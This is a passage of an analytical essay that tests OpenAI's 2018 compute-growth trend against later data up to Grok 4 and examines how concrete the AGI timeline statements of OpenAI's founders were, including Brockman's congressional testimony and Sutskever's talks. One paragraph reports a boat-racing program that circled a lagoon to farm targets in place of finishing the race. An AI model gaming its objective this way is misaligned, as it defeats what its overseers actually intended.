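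### Who could pay for it

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Ryan Carey (2018) calculated how long anyone could afford the trend. He started from a rough estimate that AlphaGo Zero had cost $10 million, including experiments before the final run. Compute was growing tenfold a year, while its price was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

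Carey assumed that no one would spend more than $200 billion on one experiment. That was about 1 percent of US gross domestic product, roughly the share the country had spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. If the trend continued, the largest experiment would cost that much within five or six years. Amazon and Google each had research budgets of around $20 billion, and a company that spent all of it on one experiment could keep up with the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years. Special AI chips that made compute a thousand times cheaper would add only another three or four years. So he expected the trend to end within 3.5 to 10 years, unless AI made the whole economy grow tenfold or more each year. He stressed that it could end sooner.

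In *AI and Compute*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, Lohn and Musser (2022) estimated the cost of continuing the trend. They used Google's rental price for its AI chips, about $450 per petaflop/s-day. At that price, the largest model on the trend line would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021. The cost would have matched that of the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, exceeded that of one year of the Apollo programme by October 2024, and passed the GDP of the United States in June 2026.

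Cheaper chips would only briefly delay the point at which the cost passed US GDP, because the cost was growing so fast. The date would move from June 2026 to November 2026 if the amount of compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

Chips might also run out before the money did. Lohn and Musser estimated that data centres bought about 35 million AI chips a year. By December 2025, training the largest model on the trend line would take every AI chip in every data centre in the world for three years. If they had undercounted the chips by a factor of ten, the trend would reach this point one year later.

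Lohn and Musser thought the slowdown might already have begun, because GPT-3, the text generator OpenAI released in 2020, took only 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, while their trend line was at 20,000 on the day of its release. They concluded that future progress would rely more on better algorithms and less on larger training runs. They were right that the 3.4-month trend could not last, but compute could still grow fast after the trend broke, at a slower rate that companies were willing to pay for.

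### Carey's brain milestones

Carey also asked how much compute the trend would reach before the money ran out. Unlike Altman in his 2015 footnote, he compared the brain with the compute needed for training.

Carey's main milestone was the amount of compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. A program with that much compute and similar data to a person's, if it learned as efficiently as a person, should end up able to learn what an 18-year-old can. AI Impacts had collected estimates of the brain's computing speed, and their median was 10^18 operations a second, or 1,000 petaflop/s. Eighteen years is 6,570 days, so the simulation would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days. Carey expected the trend to reach that amount within 3.5 years, by about the end of 2021.

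The estimates varied enormously around that median. The lowest estimate for the brain, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, implies 200 petaflop/s-days, and AlphaGo Zero had already used nine times that. The highest, which includes the chemistry inside each cell, implies 7 × 10^13, and Carey thought the trend would hit its economic limit before training runs reached that size. Carlsmith's later best guess of 10^15 operations a second implies about 6,600 petaflop/s-days, less than two doublings above what AlphaGo Zero used.

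Programs may learn more slowly than people, so Carey also considered simulating a brain for longer. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman after about 2.5 million games, or 285 years of continuous play at an hour per game. Simulating a brain for 285 years instead of 18 takes 16 times as much compute, which would delay the milestone by only 14 months if the trend continued. Simulating the evolution of all nervous systems would take at least 3 × 10^21 petaflop/s-days, which Carey thought was many decades away.

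Carey was unsure which milestone, if any, mattered for AGI. A designer might provide an efficient algorithm using almost no compute, or general intelligence might need far more training examples than Go. He also suggested a simpler test based on the gap between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, which was about five years but which he rounded to six. Under this test, anyone who thinks AGI is further beyond AlphaGo Zero than AlphaGo Zero was beyond AlexNet should expect to wait more than six years.

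### Garfinkel's pessimistic reading

Most people took the study as a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, and Brockman used it that way in talks and before Congress. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Ben Garfinkel argued that the study could just as easily be a reason to expect powerful AI later. He pointed out that everybody already knew how much AI had improved since 2012, and the study showed only that the improvement had taken much more compute than people realised.

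Suppose programs' scores on some test had risen by 30 points since 2012, and people believed compute had risen tenfold. They would expect the next tenfold increase to bring another 30 points. But a 300,000-fold increase is about five and a half tenfold increases, so each tenfold increase would have brought only five to six points, and people who learned this should expect less from the next one. Since compute could not keep growing at that rate, progress should also slow fairly soon.

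Garfinkel noted that people in other fields read such figures this way. When drug companies keep spending more on research but discover new drugs at the same rate, people don't treat the rising budgets as good news.

He allowed one exception. If some fixed amount of compute, such as Carey's estimate for a human childhood, is nearly enough for AGI, faster growth in compute means AGI arrives earlier, perhaps in five years instead of ten. But the study does not show that such a threshold exists, so it could be a reason to expect AGI sooner only for people who already believed in one.

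Garfinkel's logic was sound, and he was right that the growth would not last. His expectation that progress would disappoint when it slowed has held up less well. GPT-3 came two and a half years after AlphaGo Zero and used only about twice the compute, yet it wrote news articles that people mistook for human work. Earlier transformers had been so small that OpenAI could scale them up enormously without far exceeding the previous compute record. From the original transformer to GPT-3, training compute grew about 41,000-fold in under three years. An average over the largest AI projects of any kind can miss a method that still uses little compute but is improving quickly. Garfinkel similarly noted that OpenAI's data covered only the best-funded projects, and that the compute available to a typical good researcher might matter more.

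### Why a larger sample gave 5.7 months

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, repeated the measurement with 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. They estimated compute the same way OpenAI had, then fitted straight lines to its logarithm. To see how much chance could have affected the fit, they refitted the lines to 1,000 random resamplings of the data and varied each estimate by up to a factor of two.

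"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" (2022) reports a doubling time of about 21 months before 2010, in line with OpenAI's addendum, and 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022. Doubling every 5.7 months multiplies compute by 4.3 a year, while OpenAI's rate multiplies it by more than 11. Over five years, compute would grow about 140 times as much at OpenAI's rate.

Sevilla and colleagues then restricted their data to OpenAI's period, from AlexNet to AlphaZero. With 31 systems instead of OpenAI's 15, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, so Amodei and Hernandez had measured those years about right. But the 95 percent interval ran from 2.8 to 6.2 months, which includes the 5.7 months they had found over the decade. Even with twice as much data from those five years, they could not clearly distinguish that slower rate from the one OpenAI reported.

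From AlphaZero to early 2022, training compute doubled every 4.5 months. It grew faster both in this period and in the one before it than over the two combined, when it doubled every 5.7 months. This is possible because the fitted line for the first period ends at 10^21 operations, while the line for the second begins about 20 times lower, at 5 × 10^19. A few enormous systems at the end of 2017, mostly versions of AlphaGo, had pulled the first line up, and most of the systems that followed were far smaller.

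Sevilla and colleagues favoured the explanation that training compute split into two trends in late 2015. Big companies began to train a few very large models, which at first used about a hundred times as much compute as the others, and the compute for these large models doubled every 9.9 months. Compute for ordinary models kept growing at its old pace. On this account, OpenAI had fitted a single line to both kinds and mistaken the jump between them for faster growth. But Sevilla and colleagues had picked out the large models by eye and then chosen a statistical threshold that matched, and they said they were not confident in the distinction. A single trend that slowed after 2017 is a simpler explanation that also fits the data.

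OpenAI's headline figure was about the largest training runs, so under either explanation, record-breaking systems are a better comparison than the 5.7-month figure. The compute used to train them doubled every 7.5 months from 2016 to 2022 if AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master are excluded, and noticeably more slowly if they are included. Sevilla and colleagues warned that a few projects using unusually large amounts of compute can dominate a list of records. OpenAI's list had the same weakness, and it ended with one such project, AlphaGo Zero.

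### From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4

The simplest way to test OpenAI's trend is to extend it and compare the result with a recent model. Carey estimated that training AlphaGo Zero took 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 operations. That is about 320,000 times OpenAI's hardware-based estimate for AlexNet, which is consistent with OpenAI's headline claim of a more than 300,000-fold increase.

The endpoint is Grok 4, which Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI, lists its training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. That September, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) used the same estimate as the starting point for a question about when somebody will pass 10^27 operations.

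The 93 months from October 2017 to July 2025 are long enough for 27.4 doublings of 3.4 months each. The table compares this rate with slower ones from the same starting point.

| Doubling time | Growth in 93 months | Operations in July 2025 | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months (OpenAI) | 170 million-fold | 2.8 × 10^31 | 55,000 times too high |
| 5.7 months (Sevilla and colleagues, all systems) | 82,000-fold | 1.3 × 10^28 | 26 times too high |
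| 9.9 months (Sevilla and colleagues, large models) | 670-fold | 1.1 × 10^26 | about 5 times too low |
| 24 months (Moore's law) | 15-fold | 2.4 × 10^24 | 210 times too low |

Extrapolating OpenAI's rate gives a training run between 10,000 and 100,000 times too large. At Lohn and Musser's price of $450 per petaflop/s-day, a run of that size would cost about $140 trillion, seven times the US GDP that Carey had assumed. If the trend had continued, someone would have trained a model as large as Grok 4 in early 2021.

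This test is slightly unfair to OpenAI because it starts from AlphaGo Zero, which was well above the general trend. Doubling AlphaGo Zero's compute every 3.4 months gives 1.1 million petaflop/s-days by the day OpenAI released GPT-3, when Lohn and Musser's line was only at 20,000. Extending their line to July 2025 gives about 5 × 10^29 operations, roughly a thousand times Grok 4's compute. That error is nearly two orders of magnitude smaller than the error from starting at AlphaGo Zero.

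The actual growth, from 1.6 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^26, is about 3,100-fold, or 11.6 doublings, on average one every eight months. The record doubled only once in the 31 months between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3. It then doubled between ten and eleven times in the 61 months from GPT-3 to Grok 4, once every 5.8 months.

OpenAI's trend had therefore stopped at about the time Amodei and Hernandez described it. Anyone confident in May 2018 that it would not continue would have been right, though perhaps only by luck. Carey's limits on spending would have allowed the trend to continue for much longer. AlphaGo Zero may have been unusually expensive. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3, so laboratories may have spent less on their largest runs for a while.

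### How fast compute has grown since

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90 percent interval is fourfold to sixfold. This is less than half of OpenAI's annual growth factor, but still well above the 1.4 of Moore's law.

Recent estimates are less reliable than those of 2018, because companies now often keep the details secret. Amodei and Hernandez could ask most of the researchers to confirm the figures, but Epoch AI has to infer some of them from test scores or remarks about cost. It puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Amodei's company Anthropic, between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 operations, a ninefold range, and labels its figure for the larger Claude Opus 4 "speculative". A company may well have used more compute than Grok 4 required without disclosing it. Even if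 the estimates were too low by a factor of ten, compute would still have grown more slowly than the 3.4-month trend predicted.

Cheaper compute helped the growth continue. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, or about $85 per petaflop/s-day, less than a fifth of the price Lohn and Musser used. That total is close to what they had calculated for the largest model on the trend at the end of 2021, about three and a half years before Grok 4 came out.

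Grok 4 also used nearly 6 million petaflop/s-days, close to the 7 million in Carey's simulated childhood, a level he had expected the trend to reach by about the end of 2021. The milestone assumes an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person, so using similar compute does not make Grok 4 equivalent to an 18-year-old.

The limits that Carey described still apply, but they are further off. Epoch AI finds that the cost of the largest training runs is rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow from $490 million in mid-2025 to Carey's figure of $200 billion in about 2030. Epoch AI puts the world's capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year, as much as OpenAI thought the world spent on all hardware in 2018. Spending could not accelerate much further without dramatic economic changes.

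Developers have also trained their models for longer each year, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the growth since 2018. It expects runs to reach nine months by around 2027. After that, waiting for better chips and algorithms makes more sense than training for longer, so companies would have to buy more chips to keep training compute growing as fast.

A bigger training run does not always produce a better product. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 disappointed many people in early 2025. Earlier GPT models were each about a hundred times larger than the last. To continue that pattern, GPT-4.5's successor, GPT-5, would have needed 10^27 operations for its initial training, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI broke with the pattern.

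Training compute grew more slowly than OpenAI's trend implied, but still fast enough to change a forecast substantially. Suppose a forecaster in October 2017 believed AGI would need a million times AlphaGo Zero's compute. If she assumed that compute would double every two years, in line with Moore's law, she would have expected a training run that large in 2057. At OpenAI's rate it would have come in mid-2023, and at the average pace from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4 it would come in early 2031. Measured against the 2031 date, her forecast would have been about eight years too early using OpenAI's trend and about 26 years too late using Moore's law.

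## Testimony and talks in 2018

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI wrote only that the timeline to AGI was uncertain. Less than three months later, Greg Brockman told Congress that nobody could confidently rule out AGI in the near future, and in November Ilya Sutskever called this "a serious possibility". Neither man gave a year. The change since 2015 was mostly in emphasis. If AGI is hard to predict, it might come soon or take two centuries. OpenAI had allowed for both an early and a late arrival in 2015, but by 2018 its leaders were talking mainly about an early one.

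### Brockman before Congress

Two subcommittees of the House science committee held a hearing on AI on June 26, 2018. According to the committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), chairwoman Barbara Comstock opened by saying AGI was decades away. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which investigates and advises for Congress, then said general AI was unlikely for decades, "if at all", and Brockman spoke next.

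In his written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, Brockman explained more fully than he could in his five-minute speech that OpenAI worked on the challenges of AGI because they were neglected and "may happen sooner than is commonly believed". Like Altman's "sooner than most people think", this gives no date. Someone who expects AGI in 2070 can truthfully say it to people who expect it in 2100. But the common belief at the hearing was that AGI was "decades" away, so Brockman was at least suggesting that it might take less than about 20 years.

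Brockman divided AI into algorithms, data and compute, and argued that two of the three were becoming less of an obstacle. He wrote that new systems relied less on data labelled by people. One of OpenAI's language models, for example, had learned from 7,000 books. Programs could also generate their own data in simulators. OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2, practised against itself for the equivalent of 180 years every day. Brockman put a top professional's experience at 12,000 hours or more, so each day of the system's practice equalled the experience of up to 130 top professionals.

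That demonstrates that compute can replace data in a video game, which is already a simulator. Brockman's examples of what an AGI would do included starting companies and making business deals, but nobody has a simulator in which a program can practice these a million times and learn from its failures.

On compute, Brockman cited the study OpenAI had published the month before, with its 3.5-month doubling time, and concluded that data and compute were "rapidly becoming less significant bottlenecks". This doesn't quite follow, because if laboratories needed 300,000 times more compute to get their results, compute may have been what they were shortest of. Later in the hearing he said that universities were finding it hard to compete, partly because the Dota result had taken around 10,000 machines, so compute was still a significant bottleneck for them.

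He left open whether the "incoming tsunami of compute", together with near-term improvements in algorithms, would be enough for AGI, or whether AGI would have to wait for some future breakthrough. He wrote that OpenAI did not know and that it seemed unwise to be "too confident in either direction". This uncertainty counts against both Comstock's unqualified "decades away" and any promise of AGI by 2023.

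### What the five years referred to

Brockman came closest to giving a date for AGI when he wrote that current computing methods allowed "substantial increases in compute each year for at least the next five years". That period ran to the middle of 2023, but he was forecasting computing power rather than the arrival of AGI. The forecast was also imprecise, since "substantial" could mean either a doubling or a tenfold increase.

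He went further when he spoke, telling the members that OpenAI expected the 3.5-month doubling to continue for five years using only proven hardware. He compared the growth so far to a phone battery that used to last a day and now lasts 800 years, and said that in five more years it would last 100 million. These figures confirm that he meant the full rate, since going from 800 years to 100 million is a 125,000-fold increase, and doubling every 3.5 months for five years gives about 145,000-fold.

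Amodei and Hernandez claimed less in the study than Brockman did. The trend they described ended at about the time they wrote about it, so Brockman's forecast was badly wrong.

Brockman mentioned five years again when Daniel Lipinski, the senior Democrat on one of the subcommittees, asked why his view of AGI differed from the GAO's. Brockman answered that the growth in compute "doesn't mean that it's going to happen soon", only that "we can't rule it out". He said that for the next five years, as long as the hardware kept improving like this, "we're in a fog", meaning that confident predictions would be difficult. A listener could easily have mistaken the five years for a forecast of when AGI would arrive, which Brockman had declined to give.

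### How far apart the witnesses were

Brockman told Lipinski that he did not know the GAO's report well enough to comment on it, but he had written in his statement that OpenAI took part in a GAO-led study of AI the year before, presumably the one behind the report. Persons replied that many people in the field were "mildly skeptical" about how quickly general AI would come. He said human intelligence was hard to imitate because nobody had really defined or understood it.

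Persons and Brockman may have disagreed less than Lipinski thought. A 10 percent chance of AGI by 2030, for example, would fit both Persons's statement that it was unlikely and Brockman's that he couldn't rule it out. They could still have disagreed about how much attention Congress should give to a 10 percent chance. They were also talking about different systems. Persons meant one at least as intelligent as a human, while Brockman used the Charter's definition.

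Jaime Carbonell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, missed the hearing because of a medical emergency, but the House Science Committee's full record includes his written statement. He called AGI an "aspirational goal" and gave an example of what AI still lacked. Someone who can drive a car can usually drive a small truck after a few awkward moments. If engineers moved a self-driving car's software into the truck, they would have to retrain it from scratch, because it would misjudge distances from the higher camera and brake incorrectly.

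The third witness, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, suggested that AI might still be in its "pre-Newtonian days". In written answers after the hearing, she cautioned against focusing on AGI, because researchers did not agree that distinguishing AGI from AI was necessary or even made sense.

One member, Bill Foster, did agree with Brockman, though he may already have held that view. Foster had used neural networks in particle physics in the 1990s. He told the witnesses that the algorithms had not changed much since then, but that the difference in computing power was "breathtaking" and would bring a huge leap forward "even with no new brilliant ideas on algorithms". Brockman had not made so strong a claim about AGI.

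### The autumn talks

Brockman gave much the same argument to a technical audience on September 6, 2018, at an AI conference in San Francisco. In the abstract for that 15-minute keynote, Brockman (2018), in *OpenAI and the path toward safe AGI*, described recent results in robotics, Dota and language as simple ideas combined with a great deal of computation, and cited the 3.5-month doubling again. He promised to discuss how people should plan for AGI, without mentioning when they would need the plan. Late in 2018 he gave another talk with the title *Can we rule out near-term AGI?*

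Sutskever answered that question on November 9 in his keynote at the AI Frontiers Conference. OpenAI had reviewed six years of progress, he said, and concluded that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility." Synced's *OpenAI Founder*, a news report on the talk, lists the evidence he presented:

- In ImageNet, a test in which programs label photographs, the error rate had fallen from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.1 percent in 2016. Brockman had told Congress that people get about 5 percent wrong.
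- In translation from English to French, the best score on BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's translation matches human ones, had risen from 37 in 2014 to 45 in 2018.
- Programs could now generate detailed and convincing images.
- Programs that learned by trial and error could beat professional players at Go, Atari games and Dota 2.

These large improvements show that several abilities were advancing quickly, but not how close they were to the level an AGI would need, or how many other abilities it would need. A program that made no errors on ImageNet would be excellent at labelling photographs but not necessarily an AGI, and nobody knows what BLEU score an AGI would get.

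Neither Brockman's abstract nor Synced's report of the keynote defines "near-term". The closest thing to a definition is the five-year period in Brockman's testimony, which he applied to hardware. One person in Sutskever's audience could have taken "near-term" to mean 2021 and another 2035.

### One study behind several speeches

Brockman said in his June testimony to Congress and his September keynote that AGI might be closer than most people thought, and Sutskever said the same in November. Brockman relied on the compute study both times, and Sutskever showed its 300,000-fold increase, so the three statements are not independent evidence.

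In his oral testimony, Brockman named three dangers: machines pursuing badly specified goals, malicious people, and an economy that grows without improving human lives. Sutskever warned of the same three in November, and the two men repeated them in a joint post the following March, so these were evidently OpenAI's agreed talking points.

Sutskever's benchmarks add evidence, because a translation score is measured separately from the size of a training run. But much of the improvement in those scores came from more compute, and expecting them to keep improving at that pace meant expecting compute to keep growing. Every version of the argument lost this support when growth in the largest training runs stalled after 2017.

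### Sutskever's "tens of years"

Sutskever sounded much less urgent in a podcast interview with the writer Byron Reese. He said computers would eventually become at least as smart as people in every way, and that this might take "tens of years, it's unknown". Later in the interview he placed this in "the far future, many years or decades away".

He said this after he had come to think AGI might be near. Gigaom's *Voices in AI Episode 85* (2019) dates the episode to April 18. In the transcript, he mentions that OpenAI has recently released the language model GPT-2, which it announced in February 2019. He was therefore speaking three to five months after his keynote.

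Both statements can be true. If Sutskever gave AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2024 and a 50 percent chance by 2045, for example, he could have told the conference that near-term AGI was a serious possibility and told Reese that it would probably take decades. But each audience heard only part of that view.

Reese suggested to Sutskever that Musk said five years and Andrew Ng said five hundred because nobody knew how to build an AGI. Sutskever agreed that nobody knew how long it would take. He was more confident that it was possible, partly because the brain is made of matter. He argued that a data centre the size of a country could in principle simulate every molecule in a person's brain, and that the simulation should process information just as the person does. This is a reasonable argument that AGI can exist, but it doesn't help predict when it will arrive, since people could have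 made the same argument in 1950.

In their joint post on OpenAI's mission, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that recent progress made it reasonable to take AGI seriously, "though it's hard to know how far away it is". The post is undated, but they published it in March 2019, on the day OpenAI announced its for-profit arm. Sutskever added that he had come to think AGI might arrive "on a timescale relevant to my lifetime". He was under 40, so his lifetime could easily extend past 2060.

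### From surprises to a possibility

Brockman and Sutskever began their argument with deep learning's record. Sutskever said deep learning had "repeatedly and rapidly" broken through barriers that people thought insurmountable. In its 2015 founding announcement, OpenAI had mentioned both deep learning's successes and the disappointment of chess, but in 2018 the speakers listed only successes.

A list of barriers that have been overcome leaves out those that remain. At the time of the keynote, these included reasoning, abstraction and learning without labelled data, according to Synced. A fairer test would be to list 20 barriers in 2012 and count how many had been overcome by 2018. A count of 15 would be evidence against the doubters, but a count of four would mean they had been mostly right, even though four examples are enough for a keynote.

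Sutskever told Reese a story that shows the danger of taking a run of quick successes as a sign that the rest will be easy. The researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to found the field of AI had computers too small to learn anything interesting, but within a year or so people could write programs that proved little theorems in geometry. They concluded that they could soon do everything. Sutskever told the story to explain why learning programs had to wait for faster machines.

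The next part of the argument is that nobody knew how much compute an AGI would need, so nobody could rule out having enough within five years. This is true, but it would also have been true if compute had been growing slowly. The point is worth considering only if faster growth makes AGI in that period significantly more likely.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much. Suppose someone in 2018 thought AGI might need between 1 and 10^20 times AlphaGo Zero's compute, and gave each tenfold step in that range a 5 percent chance. The table shows the chance that the largest training run would reach the required amount within five years. The last column assumes a 50 percent chance that AGI would also require a new idea.

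| Doubling time | Growth in five years | Chance of AGI if compute is enough | Chance with even odds that it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months (Brockman's forecast) | 145,000-fold | 26% | 13% |
| 8 months (average from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4) | 180-fold | 11% | 6% |
| 18 months (Moore's law, as Brockman gave it) | 10-fold | 5% | 2.5% |

On these assumptions, AGI within five years is about five times as likely with Brockman's growth rate as with Moore's law, so he had a point. But the probability depends mostly on the assumptions, and "We can't rule it out" is consistent with both 1 percent and 30 percent. The lower figure assumes Moore's law and only a one-in-five chance that compute is enough, while the higher one assumes Brockman's growth rate, a range of 17 steps instead of 20, and certainty that compute is enough.

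### What to do at 1 percent and at 30

Brockman argued for acting early because AGI could change the world too fast for people to respond. He compared it to the internet, which took some 60 years to develop. Its builders forgot about security, and people then spent 30 years trying to fix that. He said all of this might happen much faster with AGI.

The comparison also weakens his case for early safety work. He told the members that anyone who heard a description of the modern internet in the late 1950s would have been very confused. Such a person could hardly have written useful rules about passwords. If AGI was as remote in 2018 as online shopping was in 1958, much early safety work would be wasted.

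Brockman gave a better example in his written answers after the hearing, which are in the House Science Committee's record. OpenAI had trained a program to get a high score in a boat-racing game, expecting it to finish the race quickly. Instead, the program steered its boat in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, while the boat caught fire and crashed into others. Researchers could already study this fault in 2018, and a good solution would be useful whether AGI was five years away or fifty.

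The exact probability of AGI arriving soon matters more as the precautions get more expensive. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AGI, if it arrives within five years, kills everyone, and that $1 billion of research would cut this to 9 percent. About 7.6 billion people were alive in 2018. If the chance of AGI in that time is 1 percent, the research saves 760,000 lives on average, at about $1,300 each. If it is 30 percent, the research saves nearly 23 million, at about $44 each. Both costs per life are so low that a government could justify the research without knowing which probability was right. Synced quotes the philosopher Vincent Müller making much the same argument as Karpathy had in 2015, but with a 3 percent possibility instead of 1 percent.

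If the same reduction costs $100 billion, the sum Altman had suggested on stage in 2015, each life saved costs about $4,400 at 30 percent and $130,000 at 1 percent. The lower figure is close to what a good health charity spends to save a life. At the higher figure, a government could save far more people by spending the money on vaccinating children.

How likely people think AGI is in the near term also affects their ordinary decisions. A student who thinks there is a 1 percent chance of AGI within five years can train as an accountant without thinking much about AGI, but at 30 percent she might want a different plan. A safety researcher who puts the chance at 30 percent should work on the neural networks that laboratories already have, because there may not be time for anything else, while one who puts it at 1 percent might do more good by teaching PhD students.

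Brockman told Congress that he wanted governments to measure how fast AI was progressing and to compare results with other countries, and he said that existing agencies could do it. This would cost little and makes sense at either probability, and good measurements would help people work out which probability was nearer the truth. His argument was strong enough to justify that request, but not a request to halt large training runs or to spend $100 billion.

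### Marcus's objection

Synced contrasted Sutskever's view with that of Gary Marcus, a professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, who thought OpenAI was relying on the wrong method. Marcus argued that deep learning was unlikely to produce AGI by itself, and that people should see it "not as a universal solvent, but simply as one tool among many". He expected AGI to come through a better understanding of the human mind.

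The hearing record contains evidence that supports him. Carbonell's truck is one example. Li described another, a captioning program in her laboratory that summarised a photograph as a man riding a horse. It had recognised the objects correctly but missed that both were statues, which anyone would notice first.

Sutskever conceded to Reese that "important missing pieces exist", but expected deep learning to remain in use until somebody built general intelligence. His reason was that the same learning algorithm already worked for vision, speech, games and language, which suggested that it was very general. Brockman conceded in his written answers that he expected many insights relevant to AGI to come from sciences other than machine learning. That leaves a narrower disagreement about how much is missing and whether deep learning will be at the centre of an AGI or one part among several.

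Marcus's objection weakens the argument from compute, because the more ideas researchers still need, the less they can learn about the date from the size of their training runs. Someone who agreed with him would put the odds that compute is enough far below the even chance in the table, which would lower every figure in the last column. The objection does not rule out near-term AGI, since somebody might find the missing tools next year.

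The dispute remains open. Deep learning has since produced ChatGPT and its successors, but Sutskever himself said that the age of scaling was giving way to another age of research, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

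## How concrete the dates were

Between 2014 and 2018, OpenAI's founders named several years and gave a few probabilities, but they hardly ever attached both to an event that people could recognise when it happened. The table lists fifteen of their statements with answers to the four questions about event, time span, probability and condition. The last column shows whether anything that happens by a definite date could prove the statement wrong.

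In November 2016, Brockman warned a Senate subcommittee against hype because advanced AI "has seemed just around the corner for decades" (*Statement of Greg Brockman*). In June 2018, the day before his House testimony, a reporter asked him how far away human-level intelligence was. He gave no date and replied that the framing of the question "isn't quite right" (VentureBeat, *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence*, 2018).

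| Speaker and date | Kind of text | Event | Time span | Probability | Condition | Could it prove wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, Nov 2014 | Email, posted on Edge | "Something seriously dangerous" | 5 years, 10 at most | None | None | No |
| Altman, Feb 2015 | Essay | SMI | "At some point" | "Very likely" | None | No |
| Altman, Mar 2015 | Essay | SMI | "Decades away" | "Probably" | None | Only if SMI comes early |
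| OpenAI, Dec 2015 | Founding announcement | Human-level AI | None | None | None | No |
| Karpathy, Dec 2015 | Interview | A threat from AI | Not for 5 to 10 years | None | None | Only if a threat came early |
| Musk, Feb 2016 | Private email | DeepMind creates a "deep mind" | 2 to 3 years | Likely above 10%, perhaps not above 50% | None | No |
| Brockman, Nov 2016 | Senate testimony | "Advanced AI" | None | None | None | No |
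| Musk, June 2017 | Tweet | AI outperforms humans at everything | 2030 to 2040 | "Probably" | None | Yes |
| Sutskever, July 2017 | Private email | AGI | 2023 to 2025 at the earliest | "An actual chance" | The right algorithm, and hardware ten times faster each year | No |
| Altman, Dec 2017 | Essay | Humans merge with machines, or something surpasses them | 2025 to 2075 | None (other people's guesses) | None | No |
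| OpenAI, Apr 2018 | Charter | A rival builds AGI | 2 years, from no fixed date | Above 50% | The rival is careful about safety | No |
| Brockman, June 2018 | Interview | Human-level AI | None | None | None | No |
| Brockman, June 2018 | House testimony | AGI | "Sooner than is commonly believed" | "We can't rule it out" | Hardware keeps improving | No |
| Brockman, June 2018 | House testimony | Training compute keeps doubling every 3.5 months | 5 years | "We expect" | None | Yes |
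| Sutskever, Nov 2018 | Keynote | AGI | "Near term" | "A serious possibility" | None | No |

Nine of the statements concern SMI, human-level AI, AGI or something equally demanding. Eight include a number of years, two include a numerical probability and three depend on a condition. Only the Charter's clause, which is not a forecast, has a definite entry under all four questions.

Nothing could prove eleven of the fifteen statements wrong, and two more could be proved wrong only if something happened early. The other two were Brockman's forecast about computing power and Musk's tweet. Musk took the event he predicted from a survey that other people had designed.

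### The hard cases

Some of these ratings are debatable. When Altman gave the range of 2025 to 2075, he was reporting what his acquaintances guessed. He would have been wrong if most of them had been guessing 2100, so people could have checked his claim by polling them in 2017, but can't check it by seeing what machines do in 2076.

If "decades away" means at least two decades, SMI in 2029 would count against Altman, though less strongly because he said "probably." Any arrival after those two decades would fit his prediction, even one in 2300. The prediction is still the most informative thing he said about timing in these years, because it implies that SMI would more likely than not take at least 20 years.

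Sutskever gave no date for "near term" and no probability for "serious possibility", and his claim needed both to be testable. If he had called AGI "a serious possibility by 2025", he could have said in 2026 that serious possibilities often fail to happen. If he had given it a 90 percent chance "in the near term", he could have kept saying that the near term had not ended.

The Charter's clause is a promise that OpenAI could break, not a prediction that could prove false. It would become evidence about timelines only if OpenAI invoked it, because that would mean OpenAI thought a rival was probably less than two years from AGI.

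Brockman's five-year forecast for computing power, by contrast, was specific and turned out to be wrong. But its failure is weak evidence about AGI, since somebody might have found an algorithm that needed far less compute.

Brockman's refusal to give VentureBeat a date is harder to classify, because he also explained why nobody should expect one. He said the field was in a fog and would stay there "until the landscape stops changing so rapidly". Unlike the five-year fog he described to Congress, this one had no end date. Taken literally, his answer means nobody can ask for a forecast until progress slows, which is when a forecast would matter least. But people do extrapolate badly from trends that keep changing.

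### Who gave numbers, and where

Musk gave a timeframe in years in all three of his statements, but defined the event in only one. The only calendar years Altman gave were other people's. Brockman made four of the statements, more than anyone else, but the only numbers he gave were about hardware. Sutskever gave a timeframe in years for AGI in a private email, but left it out when he spoke in public 16 months later.

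All three emails give a figure in years, as do five of the twelve statements intended for the public: Karpathy's reassurance, Musk's tweet, Altman's relayed guesses, the Charter's clause and Brockman's compute forecast. Of those five, only Musk's tweet gives a founder's own dates for machines overtaking people.

The founders' statements did not become more precise over time. A third of them date from 2018, and only one of those, about compute, could be proven wrong. The founders did come to emphasize an early arrival more, but neither Brockman nor Sutskever said what odds he had given it before or how much his view had changed.

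These totals depend on which statements the table includes. OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and a longer list of public remarks would include many more without dates. The gap between the emails and the public statements is therefore suggestive, but three emails are too few to measure it.

### People who gave dates and odds

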